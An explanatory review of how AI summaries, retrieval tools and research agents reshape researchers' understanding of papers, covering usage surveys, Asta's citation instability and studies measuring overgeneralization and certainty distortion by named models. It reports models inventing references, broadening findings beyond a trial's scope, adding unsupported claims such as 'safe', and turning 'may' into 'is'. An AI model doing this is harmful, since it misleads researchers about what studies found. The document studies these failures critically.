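# How AI summaries and literature reviews change what researchers believe about findings

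## What are these tools, and how many researchers rely on them?

An AI summary of research is a language model's account of one or more papers. A language model is an AI system trained on text that writes an answer piece by piece. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made such systems familiar to the public. Researchers now ask them what a paper found, which papers bear on a question, and what a whole literature shows overall. They used to get those answers from an abstract, a colleague, a search engine or a review article, any of which can also be wrong about a paper. The important questions are where a model's account differs from the paper and whether the difference changes what the reader believes.

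The tools differ mainly in what text the model is given when it writes. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT can answer from its training alone or from a file the user attaches. Most chatbots can now also search the web, which makes them harder to distinguish from the other tools.

A retrieval-augmented tool searches a collection of papers, then uses a language model to write an answer from the passages it found. Asta, made by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a well-documented example. Ai2 says Asta searches an index of 100 million abstracts and 12.4 million full texts, picks the best passages, and turns them into a "readable mini-review".

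A deep research agent searches and reads repeatedly, using what it has read to guide the next search, then writes a report with citations. Google launched one called Deep Research in December 2024, and OpenAI followed in February 2025. Writers use these labels loosely, though. Ai2's *Making AI citations count with Asta* describes Asta as retrieval-augmented and OpenAI's agent as something similar, while other writers classify Asta as deep research.

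Software for systematic reviews has a narrower job. A systematic review finds, selects and combines all studies on a question using rules set in advance. In a program such as Rayyan, reviewers load thousands of search results. As they mark each one for inclusion or exclusion, the software ranks the rest by similarity to their earlier choices. Language models have begun to take over some of this screening. *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such methods, illustrates a fixed search rule by giving its exact search terms, the database, the limit to work from 2019 onward and the search date of May 2026. Anyone can repeat the search from these details, whereas a question to a chatbot rarely leaves such a record.

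### From the paper to the reader

In a hypothetical trial, 140 night-shift nurses at two Lisbon hospitals took either melatonin or a placebo for six weeks. Those on melatonin fell asleep nine minutes sooner on average. The researchers write that melatonin "may" help people who work at night, and they mention deep in the paper that a quarter of the nurses dropped out. The article is in Portuguese, with an English abstract, in a journal that charges for access. What would a researcher learn from this trial by asking an AI tool about melatonin and shift work?

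That depends first on the search. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa, 2026) describes how Asta rewrites the user's question as two queries. It uses one to search about 108 million abstracts for keywords, and the other to search for similar meaning in snippets of around 500 words from the full text of some 12 million open-access papers. To compare meanings, the software turns the query and each snippet into lists of numbers and measures how close the lists are. Asta therefore has the body text of roughly one paper in nine. It would have only the abstract of the melatonin trial, so the model would have no information about the dropouts.

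Tools that browse the web can run into blocked pages. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), a test against a human-made review of 102 articles on a weather pattern, recommends searching with subscription access, looking at where and why the tool was blocked, and checking whether some publishers' journals or older articles are missing.

Asta then selects the 50 highest-ranking passages from up to 256 snippets and 20 abstracts. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa asked it ten questions about research evaluation on 29 October 2025 and repeated them four days later, using the same machine and settings. The reports cited 262 references in the first round and 273 in the second, but they were often different references. For the question of whether open access brings a paper more citations, only 13 of the first report's 38 references appeared again in the second, compared with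 21 of 22 for the question about schools of thought in research evaluation. Half of the reports also cited more papers than the tool had listed as relevant during its search, so papers are added or dropped at the writing stage too, and the user can't see why. Ten questions from one field is a small sample, but it's enough to show that the Lisbon trial could appear in one report and be missing when the same question is asked four days later.

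If the paper is included, Asta uses a model to pull the most relevant quotes from each passage, whereas a chatbot with the whole article attached may have all of it to work from. Asta then turns the quote into a sentence. "Melatonin helped night-shift nurses in Lisbon fall asleep about nine minutes sooner" keeps most of what the abstract offered. "Melatonin improves sleep in shift workers" is shorter and reads better, but it leaves out the size of the effect and the abstract's "may".

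Combining papers changes the wording further. Asta sorts its quotes by theme and builds each section of the report around one theme. If the study of nurses is grouped with studies of jet-lagged travellers and sleepless teenagers, a sentence that covers all three will have to be vaguer than anything in the three papers.

Asta attaches references to its claims, and readers can click on them to check. Some of these references are to papers cited in the passages Asta quotes, and for those it works only from the abstract. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa also found some claims labeled "LLM memory", which means that the model wrote them without a retrieved passage to support them. These claims had almost disappeared by the second round.

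Translation can happen at different points in this sequence. An English question may fail to match a Portuguese text. The model may also translate a passage before summarizing it, or write the summary in the reader's language, and each translation could turn "may help" into "helps".

A tool's layout also affects how much researchers read about a study. Asta collapses each section of a report under a one-sentence summary, and readers have to click to see the rest. A researcher who doesn't click might see only a few words about the study of 140 nurses.

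### Why a model smooths text, and how it invents a reference

A language model writes by estimating which piece of text is likely to come next, given everything before it, then adding a piece and repeating. It learned to make these estimates from an enormous amount of human writing.

A summary has to leave something out, and the details most likely to go are those specific to the paper. Models are trained on countless sentences like "melatonin improves sleep" and almost none like "nine minutes sooner, among nurses at two Lisbon hospitals". A model given the source can copy the unusual details, and good models often do, but it still tends towards the common phrasing. Later training probably strengthens this tendency. Developers reward answers that people or other models rate highly, so if raters prefer direct answers to hedged ones, the model will learn to be direct. Press officers and journalists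 also smooth over a paper's details, to save space and make the text easier to read. Only measurement can show how strong the tendency is in a given model under given instructions.

Models invent references through the same process of picking likely text. References are unusually regular, made up of surnames, a year, a title built from the topic's usual words, and a journal in the field. A model without search that is asked for a source on melatonin and night work can fill each slot with something plausible, including a real sleep medicine journal, without any check that the parts belong to one paper. This does little harm with famous papers, because the true reference occurs so often in the training text that it is also the likely one. With obscure papers, the likely reference can differ from the true one. Ai2 says that models asked for evidence "often cite irrelevant work or invent sources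 outright", and offers its own search-based model as the remedy. Search helps a good deal because the tool can copy the reference from a database record, but it doesn't guarantee that the paper supports the sentence citing it.

### Faithfulness and truth

Faithfulness is how closely a summary matches its source, whether or not the source is right. If the Lisbon trial was badly run and melatonin does nothing for nurses, a summary that accurately reports the nine minutes is faithful but false. A summary can also be true but unfaithful, which is easier to miss. This would happen if melatonin does help shift workers in general, as other trials might show, and a summary credited the Lisbon trial with that finding.

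Even a true statement in a summary can mislead if it didn't come from the study being summarized. A researcher weighing up a literature treats each summary as evidence from one study. If the model has filled in gaps with what it learned elsewhere, the researcher counts the same evidence twice, and a weak study starts to look as if it confirms the strong ones.

Faithfulness also depends on which text counts as the source. A summary of the Lisbon trial that leaves out the dropouts may match the abstract perfectly and still mislead readers about the paper. Whether to call that summary unfaithful or incomplete is partly a convention, so two tests can score it differently. Faithfulness is still much easier to measure than truth, because a checker needs only the summary and the source, while checking whether a summary is true can require another trial.

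### How many researchers use them

Springer Nature, one of the largest scientific publishers, ran a survey in March 2026 that drew 10,480 qualified responses from 117 countries or economies. Its press release, *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026), puts frequent use of AI for "information gathering and editing" at nearly 50%. That figure combines two different activities, and a researcher who only has ChatGPT correct their English is not getting findings from it. The share was around 48% among people with fewer than three years in research and around 34% among those with 20 years or more, so frequent use is not limited to newcomers. For the overall figure to be nearly 50%, mid-career researchers must use AI at least about as much as newcomers, unless the figures rest on different questions.

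General-purpose models made up 75.9% of the tools that respondents mentioned. Mentions do not measure hours of use, but the typical AI summary probably comes from a chatbot rather than from software built for reading papers.

The publisher Elsevier surveyed 3,234 researchers in August and September 2025. *Researcher of the Future* (2025) reports that 58% had used AI for work, up from 37% in 2024. It also reports that 61% use AI to find and summarize the latest research and 51% use it for literature reviews. The 61% can hardly be a share of all respondents when only 58% had used AI for work, but Elsevier's summary doesn't specify another group. If it is a share of that 58%, about 35% of researchers use AI to find or summarize papers. According to Elsevier's report page, 84% have used AI for work or other purposes, and if the 61% is a share of that group, the figure is about 51%. The 61% therefore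 doesn't show that most researchers use AI this way.

The broader counts are better supported. *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* (Digital Scholarship, 2025) reports that Wiley, also a publisher, surveyed more than 2,400 researchers in 2025 and found that 84% used AI tools and 62% used them for research and publication tasks. Both figures are close to Elsevier's.

All three companies have a stake in the subject. Elsevier sells an AI tool built on its Scopus database, and Springer Nature argues for "tailored AI tools for research" in its press release. A finding that researchers have adopted AI but don't trust general chatbots suits a company with a specialized product. *Elsevier's global survey of 3,000 researchers* (2025) reports that 22% of respondents consider AI tools trustworthy and 39% consider them unreliable.

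However, there is little sign that this interest has inflated the counts of users. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, which has no such product, published *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research* in 2025. The paper reports a June 2024 survey of staff at two large German research organizations, in which 25.9% of 6,215 researchers used AI at least daily and 22.2% never used it for work. That is heavier use than Elsevier found worldwide in 2024, but these German institutes are hardly typical and the question covered all kinds of AI.

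*Researchers' Use of AI for Content Discovery and Submission Decisions* (Jarvis and Penny, 2025) summarizes an internal Springer Nature survey in which only 4% of respondents relied mainly or entirely on AI to find papers. The survey received 3,825 responses from July to September 2025. More respondents used AI at least sometimes, but how many depends on the question. When asked how they typically discover research, 23% ticked AI tools and 65% ticked specialist search engines such as Google Scholar. But when asked how their habits had changed over the past year, only 25% said they still used traditional platforms exclusively, so by this measure three-quarters used AI. Springer Nature recruited many respondents while they were visiting its websites, which probably tilts the sample towards people who still go to publishers directly. The survey is also more than a year old.

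Distrust doesn't stop researchers from using these tools either. In a 2026 *Nature* poll of 1,907 scientists, 63% said the risks of using tools such as language models to help analyze data and literature outweigh the benefits. Almost 60% also thought they would fall behind without AI, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Scientists Feel Super Negative About AI, New Poll Finds*.

These figures can't show whether researchers read a summary instead of the paper. Evans (2026), in *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work*, writes for Elsevier that researchers do not use AI as a replacement for established practices, but the numbers in the article count tasks, so they neither support nor contradict this claim. One of Jarvis and Penny's respondents described wanting a summary to decide whether to read the paper in depth. That sounds like a careful habit, but it also means this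 person will know the papers they turn down only from their summaries.

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from Asta's logs. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), all at Ai2, analyzed what users did after asking a question and released 258,935 queries from February to August 2025. When Asta returned a list of papers, users clicked through to at least one paper's page in 15% or more of cases. When it returned a written report, they did so in about 4 to 6% of cases, with the higher figure for reports that a language model had judged to be good. Users may also have reached papers in ways these figures don't count.

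The 19 readers in 20 who didn't click through to a paper weren't necessarily careless. Some probably knew the papers already or opened them through a library, and about half of the people who used the report tool later returned to a report they had seen before. Asta also lets users read supporting excerpts without leaving the report, and they opened these 27% more often by their fourth question than at their first. In the lists of papers, however, clicks through to papers fell by 24% over the same period. Haddad and colleagues attribute this to the short descriptions in the list, which by then gave people enough information.

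## Do AI summaries apply findings more widely than the papers do?

A summary overgeneralizes when its claim covers more people, times or conditions than the claim in the paper. For example, "Melatonin improves sleep in shift workers" overgeneralizes a finding from a trial of nurses in Lisbon, and a reader who never opens the paper can't tell.

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) is the largest test of how often AI summaries apply findings more widely than the papers do. It compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the source texts. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so their error rates are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. The study is still the usual reference for the claim that AI summaries overgeneralize, but its headline numbers mean something narrower than they seem to.

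### What counted as a broader claim

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 200 abstracts and 100 full-length clinical articles. The abstracts were the 25 most recent from each of eight journals, counting back from December 2023. Four of the journals were medical (the *Lancet*, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and the *BMJ*), and the others were *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Human Behaviour* and *Psychological Science in the Public Interest*. The full-length articles came from the medical journals. The models produced 4,300 summaries of abstracts and 600 of articles, because several models summarized the same texts more than once under different instructions or settings.

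The researchers looked for three changes. A model might turn a finding about a specified group into a generic, a statement about a whole category that gives no quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective". Readers can't tell from a generic whether it holds for some, most or all cases. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compares how laypeople, scientists and chatbots interpret such sentences. A model might also move a result from the past tense to the present, so that "the treatment was effective" becomes "the treatment is effective". Or it might turn a description into a recommendation, so that "patients benefited from the therapy" becomes "patients should receive the therapy".

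Two specialists coded each text. They classified it as "generalized" if it made at least one claim about its results that was generic, in the present tense or a recommendation, and otherwise as "restricted". A third researcher, who didn't know where the texts came from, independently coded 100 of them. Agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so different people can apply the categories consistently.

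### Rates by model

Peters and Chin-Yee report two kinds of rate. The first, a net rate, is the number of summaries with a broad conclusion minus the number of original texts that already had one. The second counts the individual texts that a model made broader. The two can differ because narrowed texts offset broadened ones in the net rate. Claude 2 made 10 of the 200 abstracts broader and 13 narrower, so its net rate was roughly zero.

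The 100 medical abstracts give the fairest comparison because all ten models summarized them after a plain request for a summary. Twenty of those abstracts already had a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee chose the older models in January 2024 and tested the newer ones in March 2025.

| Model | Group | Summaries with a broad conclusion, out of 100 | Net change from the abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
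| Claude 2 | Older | 19 | −1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Newer | 31 | +11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Older | 34 | +14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Newer | 40 | +20 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | Newer | 41 | +21 |
| DeepSeek | Newer | 46 | +26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Older | 50 | +30 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | Older | 51 | +31 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Newer | 65 | +45 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | Newer | 89 | +69 |

The study's most quoted figure, 73%, is LLaMA 3.3's rate under an instruction to avoid inaccuracies, which raised the rate in most models.

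Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that six of the ten models overgeneralized and that no version of Claude differed significantly from the abstracts. The second conclusion understates how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet broadened findings. It doubled the number of broad conclusions, making 22 abstracts broader and 2 narrower, a split very unlikely to be due to chance. Its net rate is also within a percentage point of the rate for ChatGPT-4.5, which is one of the six. The p-value for ChatGPT-4.5 was 0.047, above the corrected threshold of 0.025 that the researchers set for this analysis. The two models should be classified the same way, either both as overgeneralizing or neither.

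Newer models did worse on average, with a net change of 32 points compared with 18.5 for the older group. Much of that difference comes from LLaMA 3.3, and without it the newer average is about 25. DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4.5 both did better than the older GPT-4 Turbo on the plain request. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training on human ratings may explain the decline, but they didn't test this, and ten models over little more than a year are weak evidence of a trend.

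Of the 200 abstracts, 108 already had a broad conclusion before any model summarized them. Only 20 of those were medical, so the other 88 were among the 100 abstracts from general science and psychology journals. The older models barely changed the count of 88. It rose to 91 with GPT-4 Turbo, stayed the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and fell to 83 with LLaMA 2. The models may still have broadened these abstracts' claims, because the coding couldn't register further broadening once an abstract had one broad claim. But the study's evidence for overgeneralization is almost entirely about medicine, where authors and editors keep their conclusions unusually narrow.

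### What one summary left out

One of the clearest cases is LLaMA 3.3's summary of a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving their blood sugar control, a much broader conclusion than the trial's authors had reached.

The summary's sentence omits the dose, which the paper gave as 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week. It also omits the paper's 26-week limit on the result, which matters a good deal because the disease usually lasts for life. The patients studied were taking metformin or basal insulin, or neither, but the sentence covers all youths with the disease, whatever else they take. The drug did better than a placebo. Without that comparison, a doctor could take "effective" to mean that it works as well as other drugs, which a placebo comparison doesn't test. The paper also reported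 that the drug had no effect on body mass index. Drugs of this class often reduce weight in adults, so a reader might well assume that this one did so in youths.

LLaMA also added "safe" to the sentence, although the paper's conclusion makes no claim about safety. The sentence kept the age group, the disease and the main outcome.

Some limits matter more than others. Leaving out the patients' other medicines makes little difference, because the trial included people with and without them. The coding rules also treat a summary that gives the dose, duration and comparison but ends with one sweeping line the same as a summary that gives none of them. Several of the study's examples do look like closing lines, with openings such as "Overall" or "The key takeaway". LLaMA 3.3's 89 out of 100 therefore means that 89 summaries contained at least one sentence without the limits, and readers may still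 have found the limits elsewhere in some of those summaries.

### Does a change of tense matter?

Much of the criticism of the study concerns tense, and its own data show that tense largely determined which summaries counted as broader. Peters and Chin-Yee break down the results for the four older models by type of change. For every combination of model and instruction, the number of summaries that became broader equals the number that moved from the past tense to the present. With GPT-4 Turbo, for example, both numbers are 41 out of 200. The definitions make this match almost automatic, because a generic is in the present tense by definition and a recommendation nearly always is. Recommendations were also rare, at 5 of the 200 abstracts for GPT-4 Turbo, so in practice a text counted as "generalized" if it stated any result in the present tense.

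Some of these changes look harmless. DeepSeek wrote that bariatric surgery "is associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers in adults with obesity, where the abstract used "was associated". DeepSeek kept the population, comparison and outcome the same. Few readers would draw a different conclusion, and many scientists would also have used the present tense.

Other examples in the same category are worse than a change of tense. An abstract about women with a history of gestational diabetes reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". The study was observational, so turning its correlation into a cause is a serious error, yet the change is coded as a shift from past to present tense. Tense also matters more when a trial finds no effect. "Coffee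 did not result in significantly more extra heartbeats" describes one experiment, while "coffee does not significantly increase them" sounds like a settled fact about coffee. The number of tense changes can therefore overstate or understate the harm.

Grawitch takes the objection further in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, and argues that abstracts in leading medical journals are about the most cautious prose scientists write, so a summary will nearly always look less careful by comparison. The discussion sections of the same papers often generalize far more than the abstracts. Readers also expect a summary to do some interpreting, so Grawitch attributes part of the effect to comparing different kinds of writing. The study cannot distinguish an unwarranted exaggeration from an inference that most experts would accept.

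Peters and Chin-Yee concede in the paper that broad generalizations can be warranted and useful, and that they didn't assess whether the original claims, or the broader ones, had enough evidence behind them. They reply that someone who asks for a summary wants to know what the text claims, and that its authors may have had good reason not to make a broader claim. Chin-Yee argues in Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* that changes in tense can make results seem more widely applicable than they are. Peters told the news site Live Science, for *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, that a generalization can seem benign or even helpful until the reader realizes it has changed the meaning.

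For a researcher, the reply is stronger than Grawitch allows. Even if dulaglutide is safe and effective for years, a summary that credits this finding to a 26-week trial gives that trial too much weight. But Grawitch's point about harm stands, because neither the 73% nor any other rate in the study measures how many summaries would have led an expert to a wrong conclusion.

### Compared with human writers

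People also overgeneralize findings, so the models' summaries need to be compared with human ones. Peters and Chin-Yee used summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarize new research for clinicians, and had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarize the same 100 clinical articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained broad conclusions.

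The paper's abstract wrongly describes an odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely". If 20% of the human summaries had a broad conclusion, this ratio would put the models at about 55%, which is less than three times the human rate. The figure also averages over very different models. Converted to odds ratios, the study's regression results range from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, accessed through its API, to 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison didn't include Claude, which performed best on the abstracts.

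The result also depends on which human writers the models were compared with. The *Journal Watch* writers are experts writing for experts, and Peters and Chin-Yee accept that university press offices, which have reasons to attract attention, might overgeneralize more. They also mention that top medical journals already commonly report results in the past tense. If *Journal Watch* does the same, its house style would explain part of the gap, because the coding closely tracks tense. The comparison shows that three models wrote less cautiously than specialists at a cautious publication, but not that they wrote less cautiously than the people who usually tell the public about research.

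Two accounts of Peters and Chin-Yee's study of overgeneralization themselves describe its findings more broadly than the paper does. Utrecht University's announcement said the models produced "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, but the study measured how broadly the summaries stated findings, not whether they were accurate. Live Science reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to "oversimplify" findings.

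In December 2023, the press office of the journal *Science* began testing whether ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of the chatbot, could summarize upcoming papers for journalists in the style of the office's own team, SciPak. Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases* says the test lasted a year. Eisenstadt (2025), who led it, reported in *Can ChatGPT help science writers* that the tool "did not meet SciPak's standards". According to Grammar Girl's *What a 'Science' magazine experiment says about the future of AI*, a podcast interview with Eisenstadt, ChatGPT could "transcribe" studies but couldn't "translate" them with context. The judges were writers whose work the tool might have replaced, and they assessed style and context more than scope. The product they tested is also long out of date.

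### The models of 2026

No one appears to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's coding on a large set of summaries by 2026 models. Grawitch used their three instructions to have ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarize Peters and Chin-Yee's article, and the summaries did not reliably contain the same kinds of generalization. The test used only one article, and Grawitch rightly calls it an anecdote.

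The best recent comparison of AI and human summaries is about faithfulness in general. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, June 2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The sources were Chinese novels, news stories, European Union laws, recorded research talks, and scientific papers paired with news articles about them. For each of 1,820 source texts, three trained crowd workers each rated six unlabeled summaries, one by a human and five by models, on scales from 1 to 5, and then ranked them.

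The raters ranked the human summary above any given model's in 66 to 90% of cases. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on faithfulness and informativeness. GPT and Claude scored higher on coherence, which may be why earlier studies that asked only for an overall preference often favored models. Liu and colleagues also paid people to write 120 new summaries without AI, to check whether the models had benefited from seeing the published human ones in training. With the new summaries, the human lead in faithfulness grew on all five kinds of material.

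The result for scientific papers is less clear. The human "summaries" in this comparison were news articles, which scored below the average of the five models when Liu and colleagues checked claims against the paper alone. Their scores recovered only when the check allowed outside knowledge. Liu and colleagues argue that human writers tend to add true background on purpose, while models more often add made-up information. That's a fair defense of journalists, but a researcher who wants to know what a paper found needs the check against the paper. None of the ratings measures overgeneralization separately, so a model could have scored well even if it overgeneralized the findings.

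One small newer test covers medicine, the field where the older models did worst. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 200 completed trials for doctors, patients and insurers, and told them not to add anything from outside the trial record. One annotator scored 51 of the summaries from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Claims that went beyond the data were the most common fault, with an average score of 1.55, while the reporting of statistics averaged 2.73. The three models had broadly similar patterns of scores, so Claude's earlier advantage did not show up here. But the models worked from only seven fields of a trial registry, and with a source that short, even correct background information counts as unsupported.

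*SciZoom* (2026) provides evidence to the contrary. Two annotators with a background in machine learning checked 223 model-written statements of what 50 papers had contributed. Neither found any unsupported statements, and 91.7% were fully supported. The partly supported ones mostly had imprecise numbers. Listing a paper's contributions is easier than stating how widely its results apply, since authors usually spell out the contributions. The annotators also weren't specifically checking whether the statements left out limits on the findings. Still, the result suggests that a model can stay close to the text when it has a narrow question and one paper to work from.

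The risk seems greater when a system draws on many papers at once. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested seven systems, a mix of deep research agents and models with web search. They extracted the main conclusions from each report. For each conclusion, one model collected supporting passages from the cited sources, and another collected passages that limited or contradicted it. A final model then scored the conclusion from 1 (a fair account of this evidence) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). This comes closer to the question that Peters and Chin-Yee left open, because it compares a broad claim with evidence from the cited sources rather than only with the wording of an abstract.

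The researchers treat a conclusion that scores 3 or more as materially misleading. Across four sets of questions, 23 to 32% of conclusions from OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 scored that high, compared with 25 to 27% from its GPT Sol 5.6, 45 to 54% from Claude Opus 5.5, 46 to 60% from Claude Sonnet 5, and 85 to 93% from Gemini Deep Research. The order is nearly the reverse of 2025, when Claude did best and ChatGPT-4o was among the worst. The tasks are too different to show that OpenAI's or Anthropic's models got better or worse, but Peters and Chin-Yee's advice to prefer Claude is clearly out of date.

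These rates are probably somewhat high. A human annotator scored a sample of 73 conclusions and gave a 3 or above to only 62% of those the model had scored in that range. Two human annotators also disagreed with each other fairly often, since whether a conclusion is "too broad" is partly a matter of judgment.

Some of the examples are fairly clear, though. One report stated that models built on self-attention, the mechanism behind most language models, need substantially fewer parameters and are less prone to overfitting, which is learning the training data too closely. The cited papers showed only that some image models of this type did well with less computing power in particular comparisons. Many such models have as many parameters as their rivals or more, and they can be more prone to overfitting when data are scarce. Another report combined three techniques that had each reduced computing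 costs in separate studies and concluded that all three together would keep large models fast, but none of the cited work had tried them together. Checking a report against each abstract separately would miss that kind of overgeneralization, because the broad claim doesn't summarize any single paper.

One reason may be that these systems read little of the papers they cite. On one set of questions, Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on search results, and Luna's typical extract was under 600 characters. An extract that short may include a finding but omit the paragraph that limits it.

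A model can also overstate a paper's scope by claiming that it covers the reader's own project. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six leading systems from OpenAI and Anthropic whether anyone had already studied research questions taken from 40 newly accepted conference papers, which Zyskind hid from the systems' searches. In one case, GPT-6 Sol answered that others had "substantially" studied whether a few past decisions can predict what personal information someone will share. But the paper it cited had tested other privacy settings and used a much longer history for each user.

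Zyskind counted a claim as a near match if the answer presented a cited paper as covering the whole question or all but one core part of it, such as the setting, method or outcome. Of 43 such claims about the conference questions, 34 were wrong. The systems were usually right about how much a paper covered when that was their only task. When they checked the papers one at a time, with the full text where available, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. The ordinary answers had come from a search, so the full text may explain some of the improvement. But in a larger test with questions Zyskind had altered from published work, the same kind of check removed 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones.

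## Do AI tools change how certain a finding sounds?

A summary can keep a finding's scope and still change how certain it sounds. Authors mark uncertainty with hedges, words such as "may" or "suggests", and a rewrite that drops the hedge presents a tentative result as a settled one. One paper proposed that the happiness of having a child "may be" strongest the first time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite changed "may be" to "is" when it paraphrased the sentence.

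Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, call this certainty distortion. Their definition starts from a function c that would score any text from 0, for no certainty, to 1, for complete certainty. The change in a single rewrite is

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

and a positive δ means that the rewrite sounds surer than the source. A model's rate of certainty distortion is the fraction of its rewrites in which δ is not zero. The rate therefore counts rises and falls alike, and a slight change counts as much as a large one. Like faithfulness, it doesn't depend on whether the claim is true.

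### Scoring certainty

Nobody can observe c, so Belem and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini compare how confident each source and its rewrite sounded, on a five-point scale with "no clear difference" in the middle. The model judged every pair twice, in opposite orders. If it rated a different text as more confident each time, the researchers counted the pair as a tie.

To check this judge, they also had 129 people compare texts from a set of 240 pairs. The people agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. GPT-5.4 mini's judgments had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human judgment, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual, so it is a fair substitute for one more human annotator. Its verdict on any single sentence is unreliable, but its random errors should mostly cancel out over hundreds of pairs.

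The judge may also detect differences that don't exist. In an early test, the researchers gave it 100 pairs generated to express equal certainty, and it labeled 13 of them different, 9 in the direction of greater certainty. Some of those pairs may really have differed, and the researchers later changed the instructions, but a few percentage points of every rate below are probably noise.

### Rates by task

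In the main experiment, five models, most of them small, rewrote 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers as a plain paraphrase or as a sentence for the *New York Times*. They also rewrote 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports as a paraphrase or in simple language for a patient. Half of the X-ray sentences contained hedges. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that sounded more or less certain than the source.

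| Model | Scientific finding, paraphrased | Scientific finding, as news | X-ray sentence, paraphrased | X-ray sentence, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Even when models paraphrased findings, 37.5 to 64% of the paraphrases differed in certainty from the source. The rate rose to about 75% when Claude and Gemini rewrote findings in a news style, and they tended to open with phrases like "Scientists have discovered".

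Most of these changes were slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only the pairs in which the judge picked one text "clearly", the rate for news-style rewriting fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%. The 75% includes every difference the judge could detect, so the smaller figures are more relevant to a researcher worried about serious misreadings.

Three of the five models, Claude, Gemini and Qwen, made the scientific findings sound more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them sound less certain. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama did both about equally often. On the X-ray sentences, Llama mostly lowered certainty.

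AI tools were most likely to raise the certainty of the findings that authors had hedged most. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano made 50 to 75% of the least certain quarter of scientific findings sound more certain, but made only 20 to 50% of the most certain quarter sound less certain. Some movement towards the middle is unavoidable because a very tentative sentence can hardly become more tentative, but that alone wouldn't make increases more common than decreases.

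Human writers also change how certain findings sound. The same judge compared the scientific findings with real news sentences about them and found a difference in certainty in 23.9% of pairs, compared with 44 to 75% for the models. The comparison is rough because the journalists had other sources and aims, and they weren't asked to rewrite a particular sentence.

Because researchers are more likely to ask about a whole abstract than about one sentence, Belem and colleagues had the models paraphrase 500 abstracts from 2020 and summarize each in a sentence. Depending on the model, 15.0 to 24.8% of the claims changed in certainty, and increases were 3.1 to 11.3 times as common as decreases. This was the study's strongest shift towards certainty, and it occurred in the task most like a literature review. But the judge first had to match claims between two longer texts, and the researchers haven't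 yet checked its judgments against human ones.

Larger models did somewhat better, though not consistently. In news-style rewriting, the rate fell from 74.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% with Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's models showed no such improvement. GPT-5.4 nano raised and lowered certainty about equally often, whereas the full GPT-5.4 lowered it more often (31.0% of cases) than it raised it (15.1%). On paraphrased X-ray sentences, the full GPT-5.4 instead raised certainty more often (16.2%) than it lowered it (2.8%).

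### Repeated rewriting

Text often goes through a model more than once, as when someone paraphrases a summary. To imitate this, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase a text five times, each time working from its own last version, and compared every version with the original. On the X-ray sentences, Claude Haiku 4.5's version was more certain than the original in 20% of cases after one pass and in 40% after five.

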